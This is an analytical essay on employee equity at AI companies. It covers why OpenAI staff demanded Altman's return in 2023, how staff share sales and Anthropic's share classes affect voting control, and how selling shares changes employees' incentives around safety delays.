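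- **Monday 20 November.** Staff sent the board a letter demanding that Altman return and the directors resign. More than 500 people had signed when Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* appeared. The total soon passed 700 of roughly 770, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.
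- **Tuesday 21 November.** Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who resigned. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return and a new board.

The sale had been due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. After Altman returned, the buyers kept the $86 billion valuation, according to CNBC (2023), and HRKatha reported that employees got an extra month, until 5 January, to decide whether to sell. The sale closed in February 2024.

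Investors also pressured the board. Some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which the South China Morning Post said was probably meant to force the directors out. Fortune reported that weekend that others had discussed joining Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. Private trading in OpenAI's shares, some of it at valuations above $100 billion, stopped on the Friday. Employees could therefore see that investors wanted Altman back and that the price of their units probably depended on his return.

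### What employees could gain or lose

The best estimate of what staff had at stake comes from text messages disclosed in Musk's lawsuit. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested units (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). The $25 billion averages about $32 million each across 770 people, but most probably had much less, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm, wrote at the time that the units of "key employees" would be worth $10 million or more.

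Even if employees had supplied all $1 billion of the units in the sale, they would have sold only 4% of $25 billion. The crisis threatened the sale, but most of the money at risk was in units outside the sale.

It isn't certain what Microsoft would have paid. GeekWire reports that Nadella confirmed the estimate of roughly $25 billion in a deposition. It describes that sum as enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, but Lightcap's messages suggest that it also covered vested units. Scott made his public offer a day after the letter and promised to match "compensation", which may or may not have included OpenAI units. Before Scott's offer, staff had only a verbal assurance. According to Best of AI's summary of Business Insider reporting, they thought Microsoft was unlikely to honour it in full, particularly for equity.

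The table shows how these outcomes could have affected an employee who held $5 million of units, valued at the sale price, and planned to sell $1 million of them.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Remaining equity | Total | Reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | $1 million | $4 million in OpenAI units | $5 million | The sale closed at $86 billion | The employee's holdings and planned sale |
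| Staff move to Microsoft, which matches everything | None | $5 million in Microsoft stock | $5 million | Microsoft offered to match compensation | The offer covers all units, and Microsoft pays in stock that vests over several years |
| Staff move to Microsoft, which matches salaries only | None | None | None | Employees doubted that Microsoft would replace their equity | OpenAI units become worthless |
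| OpenAI unravels and staff scatter | None | None | None | Some investors considered valuing their stakes at zero | OpenAI units become worthless and no new employer replaces them |

Altman's return was worth more to employees financially mainly because they didn't trust Microsoft to provide a full match. An employee who saw a 50% chance of a full match would value the move to Microsoft at $2.5 million, half as much as Altman's return. A binding promise from Microsoft to match everything would have nearly eliminated the difference. Some employees might even have preferred Microsoft's stock, since they could have sold it on any trading day once it vested.

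### The case that money drove the letter

The timing is consistent with the pending share sale having influenced how employees responded to Sam Altman's firing. They had waited months for a sale at triple the old price, and the board put it at risk by firing him about two weeks before the deadline. The employees' letter also demanded the outcome that was best for their finances, which was Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation.

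At least one employee told Business Insider that there were better chief executives than Altman, but that staff stood to lose equity and "millions and millions of dollars", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Other employees said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. This suggests the threat to move there was largely a bluff to get Altman back. But these comments came from a few anonymous employees, and any who bluffed might have done so to save their team or research as well as their money.

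Toner also mentioned the sale when she discussed the crisis on *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, in May 2024. She thought staff had heard that the only options were Altman's return or the company's destruction. Some went along because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, she said, and others because they loved their team, wanted to keep their jobs or cared about the work. She had an obvious interest in how people explained the revolt against her, but she didn't attribute it only to money.

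One person's signature can't have mattered much, which weakens the financial explanation. If an extra signature raised the chance of Altman's return by 0.1 percentage points, and the employee in the table would have lost everything had he not returned, signing would be worth $5,000 to them on average. That would still be reason enough if signing had no downside, and it had very little, because the signers wrote only that they "may choose to" resign. But with so little downside, fairly weak motives of any kind can explain why people signed.

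### Other reasons to sign

Many employees were loyal to Altman and Brockman before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted the two men and promised to resign. The resignations that Friday are stronger evidence of this loyalty, because the researchers who left gave up their jobs and any unvested units without knowing what would replace them. They may have expected equity in a new company, since Altman and Brockman were reportedly already pitching one to investors, but that was a much riskier way to make money than staying for the sale.

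The board also gave staff little reason to support it. Its public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Lightcap told staff the next day that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything related to finances, business, safety or security. According to PYMNTS, the signers complained that the board had never provided evidence for its allegations. The directors had evidence, including a 52-page memo from Sutskever that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", but employees hadn't seen it. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)).

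An employee who knew nothing about the memo and had no money at stake could reasonably have signed. As they saw it, four people had removed a successful chief executive without explaining why, then replaced his successor two days later.

Some employees felt pressure to sign the letter, according to Wccftech, which relayed Business Insider's reporting. Once most of their colleagues had signed, those who hadn't would be a small group if Altman returned. Toner has said that staff were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Senior managers were also involved from the start. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati signed first and that Altman texted her to ask whether it was time to send the letter to the board.

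More than 90% of employees signed, so the signers must have included many who had little or nothing to sell. OpenAI had hired quickly during 2023, and a person who joined that summer would normally have had no vested units. This is good evidence that a chance to cash out in December can't explain every signature, but weaker evidence against a financial motive in general, because new employees also had grants that would lose their value if the company collapsed.

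### Testimony about motives

Sutskever is the most interesting witness because he voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter. Lightcap's two totals imply that Sutskever had about $4 billion of vested units at the time. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity. He replied, "I was not concerned" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On his own lawyer's instructions, he refused to say how much he thought the equity was worth.

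He gave a different reason for changing sides, saying he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". At the trial in May 2026, he likewise testified that he had signed to prevent the company's destruction (CTech). The vote partly supports his account, since someone mainly concerned with protecting $4 billion would have been unlikely to start the crisis. But he may not have realised the risk, as he testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. By the time he signed, saving OpenAI also meant saving his own fortune, so we can't tell from his testimony which mattered more to him.

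Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he valued his stake at about $7 billion, and in the deposition he said OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked the court to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake, but the judge refused.

The $4 billion figure may also be unreliable. Sutskever put his stake at about $5 billion in November 2025, when OpenAI was worth $500 billion. If a $4 billion stake had grown as fast as the company's valuation since 2023, it would have been worth about $23 billion. He may have sold some of his stake, or later funding and the recapitalisation may have reduced it. Lightcap's estimate, made during the crisis, may also have been wrong.

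Sutskever signed the letter, while the three independent directors, who had no financial interest in OpenAI, did not. Equity may explain the difference, but Sutskever was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI every day, so he had colleagues and research to lose as well as money.

The board's silence is a weaker explanation for Murati's decision to sign the employees' letter. She had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, and she told Altman by text that the directors had explained their reasons to her, yet she was the first to sign. In her deposition, she said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). None of the texts that Field quotes mentions equity or the sale. In one, Murati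 worried about losing researchers to Google DeepMind or Musk.

The sworn evidence comes mainly from executives and directors. It contains a lot about why they acted, but very little about the hundreds of researchers, engineers and other staff who signed after them.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

OpenAI probably has the most useful evidence: the time of each signature, and each signer's start date, vested units and eligibility for the sale. Since nearly everyone signed, researchers would learn little from comparing signers with non-signers, but they could learn more from the order of signing. If money was the main motive, people with a lot to sell should have signed earlier than colleagues on the same team who had little. If they signed at about the same time, loyalty or peer pressure would be more likely. Researchers would need to analyze managers separately, because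 managers tend to have more equity and also knew Altman better.

Messages from that weekend could also help, particularly any sent before journalists started writing about the sale. Employees' reaction to Scott's offer on the Tuesday could help too. If employees believed him, the offer should have made those who cared mainly about money more willing to move to Microsoft, but not those who wanted to save OpenAI. Altman returned that night, so employees had little time to show a change of mind.

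Data on how much employees eventually sold would also help. If most of them kept nearly all their units when the sale reopened, an urgent need for cash was probably not the main reason they signed, though they could still have wanted to protect the units' value.

On the available evidence, money probably made the revolt larger and more united but was probably not its only cause. The dismissal would probably have provoked a serious protest even without a pending sale, though it is less clear that 90% of the staff would have signed the letter.

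### Legal power against a common interest

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay, and OpenAI was worth little without its staff. The executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The threat of resignations was less effective against these directors than it would have been against an ordinary board, but they still gave way within two days of the letter.

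The staff's shared financial interest made it easier for them to act together. Employees often disagree about strategy, safety and who should lead them, but every holder of OpenAI units stood to gain if the price recovered, so nobody had to negotiate over who would benefit. Microsoft's offer then made the threat to leave more believable, even to directors who might have suspected that most employees didn't want to go.

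Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman kept his job and the board members most concerned about safety lost theirs (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

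Better preparation might have changed the result. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he called the board's process "rushed" and its members inexperienced. The board didn't consult Microsoft. It gave Murati less than a day's notice and failed to persuade her to defend a decision she had helped bring about. With her support and some published evidence, the board would have had a better chance of keeping at least part of the staff.

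Waiting a few weeks for the sale to close would have removed one source of pressure, but employees would still have held most of their equity. It would also have created a legal problem, because investors who had paid a price based on an $86 billion valuation could later have accused OpenAI of hiding the directors' plan to remove the chief executive. The board could instead have asked Thrive to commit to the sale under a new chief executive. But Thrive might have refused or told Altman, and Sutskever testified that he had kept his memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear".

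## How sales move votes, and how share classes prevent it

OpenAI's October 2025 staff sale moved about 1.3% of the company to outside investors. Anthropic's 2026 staff sale moved less than the roughly 1.7% of the company that investors wanted to buy. Even if all these shares carried votes, transfers this small would rarely change the result of a shareholder vote.

### Staff sales compared with funding rounds

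Primary rounds change who owns these companies much more than staff sales do. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a $965 billion valuation, so the investors in that round received about 6.7% of the company.

| Transaction | Amount | Valuation | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
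| OpenAI staff sale, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| OpenAI primary round, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| OpenAI buyback, August 2026 | $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic primary round, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| Anthropic staff sale, 2026 | At most $6 billion | $350 billion | At most 1.7% |
| Anthropic primary round, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |

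Someone who owned 0.1% of OpenAI before the March 2026 round and sold nothing owned about 0.086% after it.

When a company buys back shares, their votes disappear instead of passing to someone else, as they would in a sale to an investor. Suppose a company has 100 voting shares, of which staff hold 10, the founders 30 and investors 60, and staff then sell two. If an investor buys them, investors hold 62% of the votes and the founders still hold 30%. If the company buys them back, only 98 votes remain, so the investors' share rises to 61.2% and the founders' to 30.6%, though neither group has bought any shares.

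| | Staff | Founders | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| After selling two shares to investors | 8% | 30% | 62% |
| After selling two shares to the company, which cancels them | 8.2% | 30.6% | 61.2% |

Investors gain either way, but they gain less from the buyback because the founders' percentage rises too.

Much of employees' equity is in stock options and RSUs, which carry no votes until they turn into shares. An employee who exercises options just to sell the shares therefore creates new votes, which go straight to the buyer.

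Stockholders also vote on only some of a company's decisions. In a Delaware company, they normally elect the directors and approve mergers, the sale of most of the company's assets, and changes to its certificate of incorporation, the document that sets out its share classes. They don't vote on whether to release a model. In an ordinary company, a majority holder can still influence that decision by replacing the board, but OpenAI and Anthropic both give most or all of the power to replace the board to someone else.

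### Why selling OpenAI shares doesn't sell the board

If the OpenAI Foundation neither bought nor sold in the March 2026 round, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%. A stake of that size would have been worth about $190 billion, close to its reported value in May.

In most companies, a founder or parent whose stake kept falling like this would eventually lose control of the board. But the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors regardless of the size of its stake, so investors could buy every share employees own and still be unable to appoint a director.

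The Foundation's right to dismiss directors is less secure. If Not For Private Gain is right that the Foundation doesn't hold it alone, other stockholders may hold it too. Investors could then use shares bought from staff to help remove a director they disliked. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so the investors would gain little unless they were willing to keep dismissing directors until it picked someone they wanted.

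OpenAI's employees now hold conventional common stock, which usually carries one vote per share. Those votes could matter in a merger or a change to the certificate of incorporation, but they make little difference to who runs the company.

### Anthropic before its listing

Before its listing, Anthropic gave ordinary stockholders more say over the board than OpenAI does. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the forum user loops (2026), lists who chose each of the seven directors. Common stockholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four. If employees had sold enough voting common shares, the buyers could in theory have gained influence over the Amodeis' seats.

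One director's resignation probably changed the balance of the board more than any staff sale. Jay Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and the Trust had not filled the vacancy by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, with the chief executive able to break ties. So for several months the Trust lacked the majority it was entitled to choose.

The more serious risk was that stockholders would override the Trust. Earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate reportedly let them do so with 75% of the voting power, later raised to 85%. An override was also possible with separate approval by the founders and certain classes of investors. But by October 2026, according to loops, the certificate no longer contained any override that worked without the Trust's consent. From this, loops concluded that the override mechanism must be in the Trust's own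 agreement, which was still unpublished.

A high threshold like 85% gives small holdings power, because shareholders with just over 15% of the votes can block the change. Suppose investors who want to end the Trust hold 84% of the votes and employees who want to keep it hold 16%. The investors can't end it. But if the employees sell them shares with 1.7% of the votes, the investors hold 85.7% and can.

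The sale changes the outcome in this example only because the investors agree to an unlikely degree and the vote was already very close. With a threshold of 75%, the same investors would have won before the sale. If they had started with 80% of the votes, a sale of 1.7% would not have brought them to 85%.

The founders were also close to being able to block an override alone. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that each of the seven held about 240 million shares. Together they held around 10% of the company. Since Amazon, Google and some other large holders had no ordinary votes, the founders held a larger fraction of the voting power, perhaps about 15%. Employee sales would therefore have mattered most if the founders had disagreed with one another or wanted to end the Trust themselves.

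Anthropic also had to warn the Trust before certain events, including the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. This gave the Trust's directors a chance to stop a takeover. The requirement would not have helped against a gradual change of ownership through staff sales, because no single sale came close to a majority.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Since the listing, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock. Two consist of a single share each, and three of the five give their holders no claim on profits.

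| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
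| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors that the Trust doesn't choose. Because the single Class F share has a majority of that vote, Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. An employee who sells 1% of all Class A shares transfers about 0.5% of the general vote, but the founders still decide the result if they agree.

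Anthropic can also issue more Class A stock without reducing the 50.1% Class F vote, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An outsider wouldn't gain that vote by buying the founders' Class A shares, because it isn't attached to them. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the majority vote.

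The founders may be limited in how much they can sell. According to a September report in Business Standard, their control would last only while three of them kept a minimum number of shares. The two accounts are consistent if the minimum is about 2% of what a founder held at the listing, which would be roughly 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

Ownership of Class A stock matters much more when the founders disagree. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a merger, 60% of Class F votes also go in favour, and the merger passes. Shares that employees had sold to outside investors could then change the outcome.

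Class F also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A holders would then elect three directors, but the Trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, although it looks to him like a body meant for good governance rather than AI safety.

The Trust has a board majority, but its powers are limited. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), its trustees can't set strategy or manage the company day to day, and one of its four board seats has an additional approval requirement. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The Trust has five trustee positions, one of them vacant at the time of the IPO, and trustees can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. Buying Class A shares gives an investor no say in the trustees'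 powers, selection or terms.

### Shares that gain or keep votes when they move

Selling Class N shares can create votes, the opposite of how most voting arrangements work. When a business partner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert into Class A shares with one vote each. Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4% just after the listing, so sales by either company could create many new votes.

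Those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share. Suppose Class A makes up two-thirds of Anthropic's stock, and an employee owns 0.1% of the company, all in Class A. That employee has 0.15% of the Class A votes. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares, that would fall to about 0.11%, even if the employee sold nothing.

The founders would keep their majority, so the effect would be small unless they disagreed. Oddly, though, a sale by Amazon could weaken employees' votes more than their own sales do.

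Transferring Anthropic shares doesn't always transfer their votes. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the S-1's exhibits include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares held by two charities. The charities get any money from the stock but can't use its votes against him. Anthropic also put about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund as Class N shares, which don't have ordinary votes.

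### The employees' own vote

Class E shares give employees a vote they can't exchange for cash. According to the S-1, the shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry a vote only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's September report described this vote as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections.

Anthropic employees lose the stock if they join a competitor. This rule would be unnecessary if everyone lost the stock when they left, which suggests that some former employees keep their votes.

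Selling shares on Nasdaq doesn't transfer any Class E stock. Consider two employees who each own $10 million of Class A shares:

- **One sells everything and stays at Anthropic.** This employee no longer has a direct financial interest in the shares they sold but can keep the Class E vote, unless its terms require a minimum holding.
- **The other keeps every share and joins OpenAI.** This employee still gains when Anthropic's share price rises, and can vote the Class A shares, but loses the Class E vote.

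The vote therefore depends more on where someone works than on how much they have invested, so no investor can build up a block of Class E votes through secondary sales, however much they pay employees for their stock.

Its most important use may be in a decision about the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The founders would need the employees' support, which gives employees something close to a veto. An override is also harder for outside investors. If it needs a majority of the general vote, they can't reach one without the founders, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%.

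It is less clear how independent a check the employees would be. They work for a company the founders run, and those who own Class A stock could lose money if the Trust's directors held back a profitable model. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, though they had no formal vote. Anthropic employees who did the same might be able to make the change legally binding.

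On the other hand, an employee vote could protect the Trust if the founders turned against it for bad reasons. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably joined because of the company's stated mission. Employees also know more about its models than most outside investors do. Class E would be a better safeguard if managers couldn't find out how individual employees had voted.

Employees who sell all their Class A stock give up one legal protection. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. In a private company, the people suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $17 billion in OpenAI's case at its last valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough.

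One Anthropic employee with $2 million of Class A stock could therefore meet the ownership requirement, while very few people at OpenAI could do so alone. An employee who had sold all their other shares couldn't meet it with Class E shares, because those have no economic rights and no market price.

### Influence without votes

Investors can influence a company without votes if it wants more of their money. Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi-backed investment company MGX have bought OpenAI shares from staff. SoftBank's two purchases as the sole buyer, in late 2024 and 2025, covered only about 1.3% of OpenAI at the prices it paid. SoftBank gained far more leverage from agreeing to invest $22.5 billion of new money if OpenAI completed its restructuring than it did from those shares.

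A firm that buys only from staff has less bargaining power. It can refuse to take part in the next sale, which would disappoint employees and make it harder for the company to keep them. But the company can look for another buyer or buy the shares itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

Thrive and SoftBank also invested directly, so it is hard to tell how much influence these firms have had through staff sales alone. OpenAI's executives also have influence over the buyers, because the company decides which firms may buy its shares and a firm that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with management. If the Foundation tried to dismiss the chief executive, repeat buyers might support the person who had let them buy. They couldn't outvote the Foundation, but they could threaten not to fund the company under anyone else.

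Investors can put this kind of pressure on directors without bad intentions. An investor with billions of dollars in OpenAI may honestly believe that a sudden change of leadership would hurt the company. The directors would still have to consider whether the next funding round would fail.

Anthropic's suppliers are a clearer example of investors with financial leverage but no ordinary votes. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the IPO. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay rent. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo.

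A revenue target could discourage Anthropic from delaying a model for safety reasons, even if nobody at Google ever mentioned the model. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, the rights probably give outsiders more influence than the 23.6 million shares that existing holders sold in the IPO, about 0.1% of the company.

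### Can anyone remove the guardians?

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried argues that the bodies meant to guard these companies' missions are either weakly constrained or removable. OpenAI's Foundation is weakly constrained because neither investors nor staff can force it to put safety ahead of the value of its own stake, and investors can't vote it out. Anthropic's Trust was removable, at least before the listing, because investors could end its role.

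It is difficult to hold a guardian accountable while protecting it from stockholders. If nobody can remove it, it may neglect its job or make serious mistakes without consequences, but stockholders with the power to remove it may do so just when it gets in the way of their profits.

Anthropic says it allows an override because the Trust is an experiment. This is reasonable, especially because the trustees choose their own successors, so a bad group could otherwise stay in charge for decades. But it matters a lot who can use the override. The new share structure appears to make it much harder for outside investors to act alone, which answers part of Fried's objection. It also gives more power to the seven founders, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check. Popular AI similarly notes that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns but concentrates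 authority in a small group.

OpenAI's best reply is that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold the Foundation to the terms they set in October 2025, including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions. A sale of shares can't cancel those terms. However, an attorney general has many other responsibilities and can't easily judge whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

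Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. That would change OpenAI's governance much more than any staff sale has so far, because it could weaken the Foundation's powers even if no shares changed hands.

Anthropic's IPO makes that request harder to justify, because investors bought more than $90 billion of Class A stock even though they couldn't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. Weak voting rights are also common among new technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about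 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

Ritter's figures don't show that founder control improves returns, because the most promising companies may be the ones able to demand it. They are also little help in predicting how investors would view control by the Foundation, a nonprofit with a duty to put its mission first. Investors may find that harder to accept than control by a founder who wants the share price to rise. But OpenAI would need better evidence than investors' general dislike of weak voting rights before asking either state to loosen the Foundation's control.

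## How selling shares changes the incentives of staff

Selling shares can make it easier for staff to put safety first, but how much easier depends on what else they own and whether the company gives them new shares.

### What a safety delay costs an employee

Suppose an employee holds $50 million of shares in a company that is deciding whether to delay a model for safety reasons, and the delay would cut the share price by 20%. The employee would lose $10 million, but only $4 million if they had already sold $30 million of their shares.

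A loss of $10 million matters far more to someone with $11 million than to someone with $1 billion. Economists often allow for this by assuming log utility, which means that a person's well-being rises with the natural logarithm of their wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount, whether it takes someone from $1 million to $2 million or from $25 million to $50 million. For this employee, the delay costs:

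- before any sale, ln(51 ÷ 41) = 0.218
- after selling $30 million of shares, ln(51 ÷ 47) = 0.082

By either measure, the sale removes about 60% of the cost.

The calculation assumes that the employee pays no tax, receives no new shares and counts unsold shares at their full price. A 30% tax on every share, sold or unsold, would make little difference, changing the two results to 0.216 and 0.081. New shares matter more, because companies usually continue to grant equity to people they want to keep.

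| Situation | Shares | Other wealth | Loss if the price falls 20% | Loss in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sale | $50 million | $1 million | $10 million | 0.218 |
| After selling $30 million | $20 million | $31 million | $4 million | 0.082 |
| After the sale and a new $15 million grant | $35 million | $31 million | $7 million | 0.112 |
| After the sale and a new $30 million grant | $50 million | $31 million | $10 million | 0.132 |

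A $30 million grant brings the possible loss back to $10 million. The loss in log wealth recovers only partly, to 0.132, because the employee is now $30 million richer and each dollar matters less to them.

A sale changes only some employees' minds. Suppose an employee also cares about the public and values the delay's benefit to other people at 0.15 on the same scale. They would oppose the delay before selling and support it afterwards. An employee who valued the benefit at 0.05 would oppose the delay either way, and one who valued it at 0.5 would support it either way.

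Most employees also have little influence over such decisions. If an objection raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, it costs the employee $100,000 on average before the sale and $40,000 after it. Both amounts are small next to a fortune of $51 million. Financial exposure probably matters most for the few executives and safety leads who can decide the outcome.

Selling makes the biggest difference in extreme cases. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A fall to zero would reduce the log wealth of the employee in the example by 3.93 before the sale and by 0.50 after it. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy.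 The question is probably a weak test of candidates' motives, since they can easily guess the answer Anthropic wants. Fore also reports that some applicants spend more than $4,000 on coaching.

Selling also weakens an employee's financial reason to prevent a disaster. Suppose the delay would rule out an accident that would cut the share price by 80%. Before the sale, an employee considering only their own money would support the delay if they thought the accident was more than about 14% likely. After the sale, that threshold would rise to about 22%, because the employee now has $31 million that the accident wouldn't affect. So a sale makes the share price matter less to an employee, which helps if their other motives favour caution but doesn't make them more cautious by itself.

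Stock options can encourage more risk than shares do. Suppose the share price is $100, and a risky launch is equally likely to double it or cut it to zero. A share is worth $100 on average with or without the launch. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains nothing if the price stays the same but gains $50 on average from the launch. This is mainly a concern with recent grants, because an early employee who can buy at $1 has nearly as much to lose as a shareholder.

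### Leaving and effort

In the log-utility example, the employee has $51 million before and after the sale, so in the model the sale gives them no new reason to leave. But it raises the amount they can spend from $1 million to $31 million. At $200,000 a year, $1 million would last five years and $31 million would last 155 years, even without investment income.

Selling vested shares makes leaving affordable, but unvested shares still give employees a reason to stay. If another $10 million will vest over the next two years, an employee who leaves gives up that money, whether or not they have sold the shares they already own.

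Selling might also reduce effort, but probably not because the employee owns less of the company. Suppose one person's extra work adds $1 million to the value of a company worth $500 billion. An employee with a $50 million stake owns 0.01% of the company, so they would gain $100. After selling $30 million of shares, they would gain $40, and both sums are too small to motivate the extra work.

People with a lot of cash plausibly stop worrying about their jobs. Fore gives base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers at Anthropic. Someone who has just sold $30 million of stock would need 75 years to earn that much at $400,000 a year, so losing the salary isn't much of a threat. A manager therefore has less power to make them work on a product they dislike or drop a safety concern.

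### Waiting for the next sale

A temporary fall in the share price costs nothing to someone who plans to keep their shares for ten years. But if an accident lowers the price by 20% for three months, an employee who had planned to sell $10 million of shares during that time must either lose $2 million or wait for another sale, which at OpenAI could take a year. That employee would rather the company announced bad news, or a cautious decision, after the buyers had paid.

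More frequent sales would weaken this incentive. If the same employee could sell $2.5 million in each of four sales a year, a three-month dip would affect only one sale and cost the employee $500,000. Companies could also announce sale dates well in advance and avoid holding a sale just before an important release decision. OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

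The prospect of a sale can also give staff a reason to stay, since they often need one or two years of service to take part and can't sell unvested shares.

### Sales as a way to keep staff

*OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) argues that private companies now use share sales as a form of pay. In the past, start-up employees accepted lower salaries and waited for a listing to make them rich. But American companies now take a median of more than 12 years to list, about twice as long as a generation ago, and few employees stay that long. Regular sales give employees a reason not to leave for a competitor before the company lists.

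The main example is OpenAI's sale in October 2025, in which about 75 people reached the new $30 million limit. Smalera thinks OpenAI had in mind the people most likely to get offers from competitors. Stripe, a payments company, reportedly held four share sales between February 2024 and February 2026. Decagon, an AI start-up less than three years old, held its first in March 2026, with more than 300 employees eligible.

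Smalera writes for Augment, which has a brokerage business in private shares and therefore an interest in presenting these sales as a lasting change. The growth seems real, though. PitchBook, a data provider, puts sales in American start-ups' tender offers at $18.4 billion in 2025, with OpenAI's October sale making up more than a third. The Information attributed a far lower figure for the same year, $1.7 billion, to Carta. PitchBook and Carta presumably count different sales.

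The concentration of money among 75 people is weaker evidence about OpenAI's aims. The earliest employees have the most valuable holdings, so they would receive most of the money in almost any sale. A higher limit favours them, but OpenAI may have raised it simply because its valuation had more than tripled since the $10 million limit applied. Smalera considers a similar objection, that a sale is just how someone who joined in 2018 gets the return they deserve after so many years. Smalera replies that companies wouldn't need to keep holding sales just to clear a backlog. That isn't quite right, because new shares vest every month and create a new backlog.

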